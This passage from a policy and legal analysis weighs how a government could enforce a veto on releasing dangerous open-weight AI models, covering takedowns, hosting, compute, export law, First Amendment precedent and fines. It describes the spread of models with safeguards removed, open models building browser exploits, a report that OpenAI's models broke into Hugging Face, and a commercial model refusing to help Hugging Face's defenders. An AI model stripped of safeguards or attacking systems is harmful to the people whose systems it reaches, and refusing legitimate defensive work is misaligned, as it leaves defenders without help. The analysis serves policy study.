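If a developer releases a model despite a veto, possibly nobody will send such notices. Meta wanted the copies gone and could claim to own the copyright. A developer that has defied a veto wants people to have the model, and the government can't enforce the copyright on the developer's behalf. The government would need its own legal basis for ordering a website to remove the files.

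### Other removals

The closest precedent for a release in breach is WizardLM-2, a family of open models that a Microsoft research team published in April 2024 and withdrew about a day later. The team explained that it had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing Microsoft required before a release. Users had already saved the weights and uploaded them again, and Microsoft's permissive licence gave them a good argument that they were allowed to. Several cloud services later sold access to the largest model.

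Hugging Face removed the model GPT-4chan in 2022. The AI researcher Yannic Kilcher had trained it on millions of posts from 4chan's politics board and then let it post there without revealing that it was a machine. People then shared copies through BitTorrent and the Internet Archive, and the instructions for a popular program for running models at home linked to both.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of 4chan, suggests that models often stay available after a site removes them. It followed links that users share to models for making fake sexual images of real people. One archive, which specialises in models that other sites have removed, held 98.7% of the models that their publishers described as sexually explicit. Hugging Face or the image-model site Civitai had deleted 63.0% of the archive's models at least once, yet they were still available for download.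 But the study included only links that still worked, so it missed any model that a takedown did eliminate, and these figures probably overstate how often takedowns fail.

Hugging Face has recently been inconsistent in removing models. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same account still offered another GLM-5.3 without safeguards to anyone who accepted some conditions. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored". Its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it is debatable whether this covers a model that will answer anything. The company did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

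If a veto order named GLM-5.3 and its derivatives, Hugging Face would not have to guess what each uploader intended.

### The official repository and the big hosting sites

The easiest copy to remove is the one on the developer's own page. A court can order the developer to delete it and, if the developer refuses, order the host to do so. Whether US free speech law allows such orders is a separate matter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face includes the weights and short commands for loading the model into common software. Programs that use those commands may fetch the model by name when they start, so removing the page would break any that had not saved a copy.

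That sort of disruption may not last long. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model. Programs that loaded the model by name stopped working, but users uploaded a copy under a nearly identical name, and developers only had to change a line of code.

Losing the official page also makes the model riskier to use. Moonshot's loading commands allow code from the page to run on the user's computer, so anyone who loads an unofficial copy has to trust a stranger's code. Careful companies may decide not to use one. Others can compare checksums, short codes that show whether a file matches the original. Pirate Face advertises this check for its links.

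The next step is to order the big hosting sites to remove all other copies. Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama (a popular service for downloading models to home computers) are American companies, so a US court could order them to act. ModelScope would probably comply only with an order from a Chinese authority.

A host can find exact copies automatically from their checksums. A derivative has a different checksum, but most uploaders say which model they started from. Garcia and colleagues could identify the original for all but 6.3% of the entries in their data. Uploaders have had little reason to hide the original so far, but an order would give them one. If they did hide it, the host could compare the weights themselves, which should work well for lightly altered models because most of the numbers barely change. Comparison would be less reliable after heavy retraining and wouldn't work for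 a distilled model, which has entirely different weights.

The enforcer could also concentrate on the accounts that do most of the copying. At least 1,055 accounts removed safeguards from models, but three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies that Garcia and colleagues found. Compressed copies matter because they run on cheaper hardware. One of the three accounts, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but other copies of those models still circulate. The host would achieve more by suspending such an account before it copied the forbidden model.

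### Who can run a frontier model without a cloud company

Many people who have the file cannot use it, because the strongest open models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At full precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte shrinks them to the 1.4 terabytes mentioned earlier, but usually reduces quality somewhat.

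To answer at normal speed, the model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has roughly 1.44 terabytes, which barely holds the compressed weights and leaves too little room for users' requests. The operator would need two such servers, or one with newer chips that have more memory, and either would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Holding the weights alone would take 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

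There are also slower ways to run the model. According to 问舟, it uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In compressed form, those parameters take up 52 gigabytes, which must be read for every token. A home computer that reads 10 gigabytes a second from a fast disk would need more than five seconds per token, or almost an hour and a half for a 1,000-token answer. A server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory might manage a few tokens a second. That is frustrating for writing software but could be enough for someone who wants answers to twenty questions about a pathogen.

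If the large hosts and cloud companies refused to carry the model, most students, hobbyists and small companies would lose practical access, as would criminals who had been paying per request. Governments, large companies and universities with their own clusters would keep it, and so would well-funded criminal groups.

Renting computing power is the easiest way around a veto. Fireworks, Together AI, Modal, Baseten and DigitalOcean were among the companies that quickly offered Kimi K3 as a ready-made service, according to 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026). A court could order companies like these to stop and could easily check whether they had. But many cloud companies also rent out bare servers and don't normally inspect what customers run on them.

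An attacker may need a large server for only a day, which costs $960 at $40 an hour. In one of Anthropic's tests, which Vonk describes, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The law could require cloud companies to verify their customers and to ask large customers what they are running, but an attacker could use a company abroad or someone else's hacked account.

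Smaller models are harder to control through cloud companies. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory for that model at 217 gigabytes, which would fit on seven 32-gigabyte gaming cards or in a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which run on a good laptop, account for about three quarters of downloads. If someone distilled a forbidden model into one of that size, cloud companies could not control who used it.

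### Products, updates and support

Companies that build products on a forbidden model are relatively easy to deal with. They have customers and contracts to lose, so most would switch to another model if a court ordered them to. Some would need time, as customers of a hosted model do. People's Daily describes a display manufacturer, BOE, that uses a system based on open Chinese models to detect and repair defects on its production lines. Singapore's SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, builds on Alibaba's open Qwen model, so an order that covered derivatives of Qwen would affect a project that Singapore supports.

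People who build hacking tools would ignore the order, but companies they rely on might obey it. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used models without safeguards, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama. The number of new applications started rising quickly in mid-2025, when Ollama was becoming easier to use and several months before Heretic multiplied the supply of models. This suggests that convenience matters more than supply, though AI coding tools also improved during 2025 and may explain part of the rise.

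A court can also forbid the developer from improving the model. Existing copies would then become less attractive over time, because open models become outdated quickly. Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, estimates how much better or worse each model performs than average. Kimi K3 scored +0.9%, and K3.1 Pro, released about three months later, scored +5.1%. Moonshot, the developer, achieved this gain through large-scale further training across hundreds of fields, which volunteers would struggle to match.

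These measures may not matter to an attacker, because an old copy remains as capable as it was at release. A ban on updates could also do harm if it kept the developer from fixing a safety fault. The committee could allow an update that made the model safer, in the hope that ordinary users would switch to it.

### Preparing for misuse

Defensive measures protect people against every copy of a model, including those that no enforcer can find. If the main danger is hacking, the most useful measure is to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic tried this in 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before a comparable open model arrived, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the open model GLM-5.3 was nearly as good. It built a complete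 attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Z.ai also gave defenders some warning. On 14 August it said it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and it gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer that defies a veto may not give defenders any advance notice or early access.

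The committee can make up for this by preparing defenders as soon as it issues the veto. It has already studied the model, so it could tell software makers and security agencies in confidence what kinds of attack to expect. Official testers who start after a release take much longer to provide this information. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, appeared 22 days after that model came out, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 20 days after its weights were published.

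A software fix protects only the people who install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack later used, but the attack still hit hundreds of thousands of computers that May, including many in British hospitals. Regulators could set deadlines for hospitals, banks and power companies to install urgent fixes, and help those that can't meet the deadlines disconnect vulnerable equipment.

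Biological risks need different defences. A model can describe how to make a pathogen, but the user still needs materials, which often include custom-made DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who is ordering. Many large suppliers already do. After a dangerous model was published, a government could require all suppliers to screen orders and add the sequences that worried the committee to the screening list.

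Screening of DNA orders has gaps too. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the most worrying designs. Some customers may also avoid detection by splitting an order among several suppliers or buying a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory.

Security teams may want to use the forbidden model for defence. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to the open-weights model GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). 字母榜 reports that Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contained the attack. A takedown order should let trusted security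 teams keep a copy, because attackers would still have the model.

### Whether an incomplete takedown is worth the trouble

According to an article in Lawfare, keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and governments should put more effort into cybersecurity. If that is right, chasing copies of a published model wastes an enforcer's time.

The reply is that many people who would misuse a model are not very determined. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made the related point to Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal could remove a model's safeguards without help, but a large website offering the result to everyone is different. The rise in applications after Ollama became easier to use also gives this argument some support.

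An incomplete takedown helps more when it takes many people to do serious damage. Suppose 10,000 people would use a model for fraud or fake sexual images, and a takedown discourages 80% of them. Even if the remaining 2,000 are the most active and would have caused half the total damage, the takedown prevents the other half.

Suppose 20 groups could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the takedown stops the two least capable groups, but the other 18 have the money and patience to find a copy, the chance falls only to about 17%. For dangers of this kind, DNA screening or urgent software patches would probably do more good than a long hunt for copies.

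Police often face a similar problem with botnets, networks of hacked computers that criminals control remotely. Another item in Lawfare compares cybercrime takedowns to mowing the lawn. The comparison fits services that sell access to the model better than it fits people who have saved the weights, since they have nothing to rebuild. After a takedown, criminals have to hack more computers to rebuild a botnet, and each time a court closes an access service, its operator has to find new servers and customers.

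A takedown also becomes less useful as other models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report* put the gap between leading open and closed models at less than a year in late 2025, and GLM-5.3 took about five months to come close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Once anyone can lawfully download an equally dangerous model, removing the forbidden one protects almost nobody. The committee could review a takedown order every few months and tell the hosts when they no longer need to search for copies.

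## Whether a court can order published weights taken down

An order to take down published weights bars someone from publishing a file, so an American developer's first defence will probably be free speech. Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, a judge first decides whether the order restricts speech at all. If it doesn't, the government needs little more than a valid statute. If it restricts speech only because of what the file does when a computer runs it, the judge usually applies intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have an important reason and not to burden much more speech than necessary. If the order targets ideas or subject matter, the judge applies strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn order, and the government usually loses.

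No US court appears to have decided which of these tests applies to weights, so lawyers argue from older cases about computer code.

### What courts have held about code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, needed an export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code, the text that programmers write and read, was speech when cryptographers used it to explain their ideas. It gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a new one, so the 1999 decision is not binding precedent.

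Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code that showed how computers work. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores. The court told the trial judge to apply intermediate scrutiny but did not decide whether the export rules would survive it.

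Universal v. Corley (2001) is the most helpful precedent for an enforcer. Eric Corley's hacker magazine, 2600, posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios obtained a court order requiring him to remove it and stop linking to other copies. The appeals court in New York accepted that even object code can be speech between programmers, but it upheld the order because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any information it conveyed to a reader.

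The newest appeals ruling gives code less protection. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to send files for 3D-printed guns to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) held for a unanimous court that code can be speech but that purely functional code is not. A judge must look at the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what it is for and what it communicates, if anything. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because music has no purely functional use. She preferred to compare code to navigation charts, which some courts treat as a product, like a compass.

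The Third Circuit left open whether the gun files are speech, despite the title of AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026). Defense Distributed had not explained what the files contained or how people used them, and turned down a chance to add those details. The ruling was therefore partly good news for technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), because they can still win protection by showing that their code is expressive.

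The company has petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court requested a response in September and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). The justices will probably decide early in 2027 whether to take the case. If they take it, their ruling could largely settle the argument about weights too.

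### Whether weights are speech

Most legal scholars who have written about weights compare them with object code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer cannot read a list of billions of numbers and learn what it means. People use the list to make a computer do something. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat releasing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not the weights.

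Paradis (2024) makes the best case that the First Amendment protects model weights, in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He argues that a language model's weights are data, not instructions. They encode a huge collection of human writing, which the developer chose and weighted, much as an editor compiles an anthology. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He also argues that it doesn't matter that nobody can read the numbers, because nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either.

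The photograph comparison answers the argument about unreadable numbers well, but it is limited because a model does more than reproduce one existing picture. It writes new text on request, including code that its developer never saw. Krause's test also depends on how people use a file, and nearly everyone who downloads weights does so to run them. A developer would reply that researchers study weights too, as Andrew Arditi and colleagues did when they found how models refuse requests. After what happened to Defense Distributed, the developer would be sure to include such examples in its court papers.

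Users have rights of their own. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the public's right to receive information, which doesn't depend on who or what produced it. According to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026), the first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech said it was "not prepared" to call it that, and the case then settled. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights could violate users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, but answers that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That answer is weaker if the veto also covers the hosted version, though users could still use other models.

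A judge may assume, without deciding, that the First Amendment gives weights some protection, and then ask whether the order survives intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court took this approach in January 2025 to the law against TikTok, which it upheld because Congress wanted to keep Americans' data from the Chinese government and was not targeting particular videos.

### Prior restraint

The government faces a heavier burden if its order counts as a prior restraint, meaning an order that forbids speech before anyone publishes it. In June 1971 the New York Times and the Washington Post began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them, and the Supreme Court refused, 6–3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable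 damage". A committee that estimates a 2% chance of disaster could not meet that standard.

The government did better in 1979, when The Progressive, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned an article, based largely on public sources, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge forbade publication, reasoning that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. Six months later, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison published a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case, so no higher court reviewed the order.

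A release veto is closer to a licensing scheme than to either of these orders. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the official applies clear standards and decides promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing models could meet those conditions. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, but the two advise lawmakers to assume courts will give models a high level of protection. A veto would be more vulnerable in court if the committee could take a year to decide or refuse without giving reasons.

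The defiant developer must also consider two Supreme Court cases about 1963 civil rights marches in Birmingham, Alabama. Fred Shuttlesworth marched without the permit that a city ordinance required. In 1969 the Court overturned his conviction and held that people may ignore an unconstitutional licensing law and challenge it when the state prosecutes them. But in 1967 it had upheld contempt convictions against marchers, including Martin Luther King Jr., who had disobeyed a judge's order based on the same ordinance, because they had not first asked a court to lift the order.

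A developer that ships despite a veto can therefore argue later that the veto violated the First Amendment, but it will usually lose that defence if it ships despite an injunction. This is another reason for an enforcer to go to court before the weights are published.

The developer will find it harder to call a takedown order a prior restraint after the weights are published. In 2003, the California Supreme Court held that an injunction against posting DeCSS was not a prior restraint, because it did not target ideas and responded to the defendant's alleged past unlawful conduct. A final judgment would still be safer for the enforcer than a preliminary order, which restricts the file before anyone has proved a breach.

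### When the file is already public

Judges dislike forbidding what everyone can already get. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White doubted that an injunction could do much good when so many people had the documents. The same problem ended DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner, a California case about a program called DeCSS. The association, which licenses the DVD protection system, sued Andrew Bunner and many others in December 1999 for revealing its trade secret. DeCSS had been online since October. A judge ordered the defendants to take it down, but programmers protested by spreading more copies, some of them printed on T-shirts.

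The California Supreme Court's 2003 ruling sent the case back to a lower court to check whether there was still a secret to protect. The injunction failed because that court found in 2004 that there probably wasn't, since the program had spread so widely even before the association sued.

Bunner is a weaker precedent against a veto order than it looks. A trade secret exists only as long as it is secret, so publication destroyed the association's legal right. A veto statute gives the committee a right to forbid a release, and that right survives even if the developer violates it. The judge in Corley's case also heard the argument that an order would come too late to be useful. He admitted that this troubled him but issued the order anyway, partly because otherwise anyone could defeat the law by publishing fast enough.

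The federal litigation over 3D-printed guns supports the same conclusion. In May 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed to remove its plans for a plastic pistol, which people had reportedly downloaded about 100,000 times in two days. The company complied and later sued. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, reasoning that if the company posted its files and then lost, they would stay online for good. Judge Lasnik's 2018 order in Seattle came after more downloads and rested on similar concerns.

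None of these judges had to apply strict scrutiny to an order against a file that had already been widely copied. In such a case, the developer would argue that the order cannot be necessary because it would prevent little harm. The enforcer's best response would be evidence that many users still need an easy download because they rely on popular sites and ready-made tools.

### What export law does with published software

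Unclassified software or technology is generally no longer subject to the main US export rules once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Posting it on a public website is enough, according to SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide from a US physics laboratory. So if a developer posts weights for anyone to download and share, someone in Beijing can normally download them without anyone needing a Commerce Department licence. The result might differ if the developer's terms forbade people to pass the weights on, as Meta's did for the first LLaMA.

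A developer could thus free a model from export control by committing the breach that the committee had forbidden.

The Commerce Department has accepted this for AI before. In January 2025 it announced a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the control left out open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reason, which was that the benefits of publishing such weights "currently outweigh the risks". The department moved to rescind the whole rule in May 2025.

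The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first in which Commerce treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as the controlled item, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the exclusion for published software gave Anthropic a plausible way to escape the order. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic sold access to the models and never published their weights. The exclusion fits an open-weight release much better.

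The rule has exceptions that a veto statute could adapt. Some published encryption software remains subject to export controls, as do gun-making files posted online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer. Commerce added the gun-file exception in 2020. A similar exception for vetoed models would let the government act against a company that knowingly supplied the weights to foreign customers, but it would not remove any copy of them.

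The president's emergency economic powers are a poor substitute, because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, made that argument about Fable 5 in a lawsuit on 23 June, a week before the government lifted its controls.

### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

Sanctions law is hard to apply to software that nobody controls. Tornado Cash mixes people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace it. In August 2022 the US Treasury made it illegal for Americans to use the service by sanctioning it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. But the service runs on programs stored on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of computers, and in 2020 its developers had permanently given up the power to change or delete the main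 ones.

Six users sued, and in November 2024 an appeals court ruled for them in Van Loon v. Treasury. The emergency powers law let the Treasury block foreigners' property, but the court held that these programs were not property, because nobody could own them or stop anyone else from using them. It noted that the North Korean hackers could still use them despite the sanctions. The judges recognised the danger, but said that updating the law was up to Congress. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list in March 2025.

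Once weights have been downloaded, a company can control its own copy, but nobody can block access to every copy. A veto statute should therefore regulate what people do with a model, such as hosting it or selling access, and should not depend on who owns it.

Meanwhile, in August 2023, prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the service's developers, who had also helped run its website and profited from its growth. His lawyers argued that he had only written software that others misused. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm asked the judge to throw out the conviction. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said writing code without bad intent is not a crime.

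Storm's case should be relied on cautiously as precedent because the verdict was split. The prosecution depended heavily on what he did after the code was public, and an AI developer that only posts a file would leave prosecutors with less conduct to cite. A veto would help them by making the posting itself unlawful. A developer that kept promoting the model or sold support for it would be even easier to prosecute.

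### One company or the whole public

The strongest argument for a takedown order is that it enforces a safety law against one company. The committee examined a product and refused to clear it, and the company released it anyway. The order doesn't stop anyone from discussing the model, criticising the committee or publishing research on how the model works. The law bars regulated companies from many activities that involve information, such as selling unapproved medical software.

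If the committee vetoed the model because of what it can tell people, such as how to make a pathogen, the order starts to look like a ban on a subject, and Paradis would apply strict scrutiny. The government can sometimes pass that test. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the training would lead to a particular attack. Mark and Scher rely on this case, but the law covered only help given directly to those groups, whereas a developer that posts weights offers them to everyone.

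An order against the developer alone is easy to defend as regulation of one company, but it leaves copies elsewhere untouched, and the developer can ask why it may not share a file that everyone else may share. Extending the order to every copy would answer that objection but would make the order look much more like censorship.

The narrow order seems more likely to succeed in court. Corley is a close precedent, and the developer, unlike anyone else who shares the file, has broken a duty addressed to it by name. The enforcer's case would be stronger if the committee based its veto on what the model can do, such as breaking into computers without help, and kept opinions and political bias out of its reasons.

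### Orders against hosts and downloaders

An injunction binds the developer, its agents and anyone who knowingly helps the developer disobey it. Hugging Face would be knowingly helping if it kept the developer's own page online after learning of the order, but not if it merely hosted copies that strangers had uploaded. The enforcer would need a separate case against the host to have those copies removed, because a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large", as Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930.

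The host would then probably invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 2018 the California Supreme Court used it to excuse Yelp from removing reviews that a trial court had found defamatory. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, and Congress can add exceptions, but a state cannot. A state veto law might therefore be enforceable against the developer but not against Hugging Face.

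Section 230 doesn't protect hosts from copyright claims, which is why they usually act quickly on copyright notices. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright may not cover weights, because a training process, not a human author, sets the numbers. Notices like those Meta sent over LLaMA might therefore fail if someone contested them.

A federal veto statute could instead give hosts a duty of their own, as the TikTok law did. That duty would work best if it required a host to remove a named file after an official notice and let the host challenge the notice in court. A vague duty to keep dangerous models off the site would lead cautious hosts to delete too much. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, GitHub removed the code and suspended its developers' accounts. A month later, the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy,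 publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it.

Sites can also limit who gets a file. According to Krause, Defense Distributed now screens its customers and refuses to send files to people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. That helps a state enforce its law against a cooperative publisher, but a customer in Texas can still pass the files on.

An order against ordinary downloaders would be the hardest to obtain. Many would have downloaded the weights from a public page before they heard of the veto, and the enforcer would have to identify each of them. A downloader who reposted the weights might cite Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast a private phone call that someone else had illegally intercepted and recorded. Krause reads that case narrowly because the call concerned a public dispute and was shared so that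 people could hear what was said. Even so, US law rarely makes it a crime just to possess a file. The best-known exception is images of child sexual abuse.

Companies that run the model for paying customers have a weaker case against a court order, because the order regulates a commercial service and leaves their customers free to discuss the model.

### The position in Europe

European judges weigh free expression against other interests more openly than American judges do, and they have no rule against prior restraint as strict as the American one. But they do take seriously the argument that an order would be futile. In the 1980s the British government obtained injunctions to stop newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1991 that the injunctions were acceptable until the book came out in the United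 States in July 1987, but that keeping them after that violated the newspapers' rights because the information was no longer secret. A developer would cite this case. The Commission would answer, as an American enforcer could in reply to Bunner, that it was trying to limit the use of a dangerous tool, not to keep a secret.

Hosts have less protection in Europe than under Section 230. Under the Digital Services Act, a host can become liable if it knows it is storing illegal content and does not act quickly. National courts and authorities can also order it to remove particular items. In a 2019 case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, the EU's top court ruled that judges could order a host to remove identical copies, and equivalent ones that the host could find without having to judge each one itself. It also said that EU law did not prevent such an order from applying worldwide.

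Exact copies of a model would fit that ruling well, because a host can find them by their checksums. Fine-tuned versions would fit less well if someone had to test each one to see if it was still dangerous. The enforcer would also have to show that the copy is illegal. A request under Article 93 of the AI Act is addressed to the model's provider, and a hobbyist who shares the weights for free may not be breaking that law.

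## Fines scaled to revenue

The threat of a fine may keep a company from publishing a model's weights, though a fine cannot bring them back once they are published. The threat works only if the company expects the fine to exceed what it earns from the release.

### When a fine deters

According to reasoning the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a fine F deters only when p × F is greater than the gain G. Here p is the chance that the state both imposes the fine and collects it.

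A public release is easy to detect, so p depends mostly on what happens afterwards. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the government sues, an 80% chance that it wins, and an 80% chance that the fine survives appeal and the company pays. Then p is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, about one half, so the fine has to be about twice the gain.

Becker pointed out that raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, while raising the chance of punishment requires more investigators and lawyers. In theory, a small regulator that punished one breach in ten could deter them all by fining ten times the gain, but judges resist fines that look out of proportion to the offence. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and in 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country. The Court has not decided whether companies have the same protection.

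A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who developed Becker's theory from the 1970s onwards, usually set the fine at the harm, H, divided by the probability that the violator is fined, p. A company that gains more than the harm it causes will then go ahead despite the fine. They intend this result because society as a whole benefits.

A fine based only on expected harm would let a company profit from ignoring the veto whenever the release earns more than the harm it is expected to do. Suppose a release earns $1.1 billion and does $400 million of expected harm. At p = one half, the harm-based fine is $800 million, the company expects to pay $400 million, and it ships. But the committee has already weighed the harm and said no, so the fine should be at least large enough to wipe out the gain. If the expected harm is larger than the gain, the fine should be based on the harm. A 2% chance of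 a $100 billion disaster is an expected harm of $2 billion, which would call for a fine of $4 billion.

A fine cannot take more than a company has, so the company has no financial reason to worry about the part of any harm that exceeds its assets. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

### Penalties in current laws and bills

No law or bill discussed here fines a company for defying a safety committee's veto, but several set penalties for something close to it.

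Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, part of SB 53, a large developer that ignores its own safety framework or fails to report an incident owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The section does not multiply the penalty by the number of days a violation lasts. Legislators had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

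New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Older guides, including the one from Brookings, give $10 million and $30 million. Those were the limits before the act was amended, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

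California's older Unfair Competition Law could cost a developer more than SB 53. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count violations by the number of people a company reached. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If defying a veto counted as an unlawful business practice, a company that served the model to a million Californians could in theory owe $2.5 billion.

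Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent, and refusing a request to withdraw a model counts as one. The same limit applies to withholding information, although Christoph gives 1% for that breach. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

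The FRONTIER Act would set a maximum penalty of $10 million for each violation of an emergency order, and each day would count as a separate violation. Breaches of its rules on independent assessment would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. The text before the U.S. House doesn't specify whether one day can contain several violations, such as one for each cloud platform that carries the model. US courts have sometimes counted violations in ways that produce very high totals. In 1981 an appeals court treated each of nearly 18 million mailings by Reader's Digest as a separate violation of an FTC order, though the penalty came to only $1.75 million.

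Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed the highest daily fine. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, such as one to shut down a model, and $2 million a day for other breaches. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the same figures. But the department could issue an order only after an incident, such as a loss of control, so a committee's refusal to clear the model would not be enough.

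The department would impose these fines itself, and a company could challenge its power to do so. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. A developer would argue that it has the same right. That objection is less likely to succeed against the FRONTIER Act, which requires the Attorney General to sue for the money in court.

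The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set a minimum fine instead of a maximum. It would fine a company at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme, and it expressly covers open-source releases. However, developers only have to take part in the tests, so they could still release a model that did badly.

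### A 60-day release

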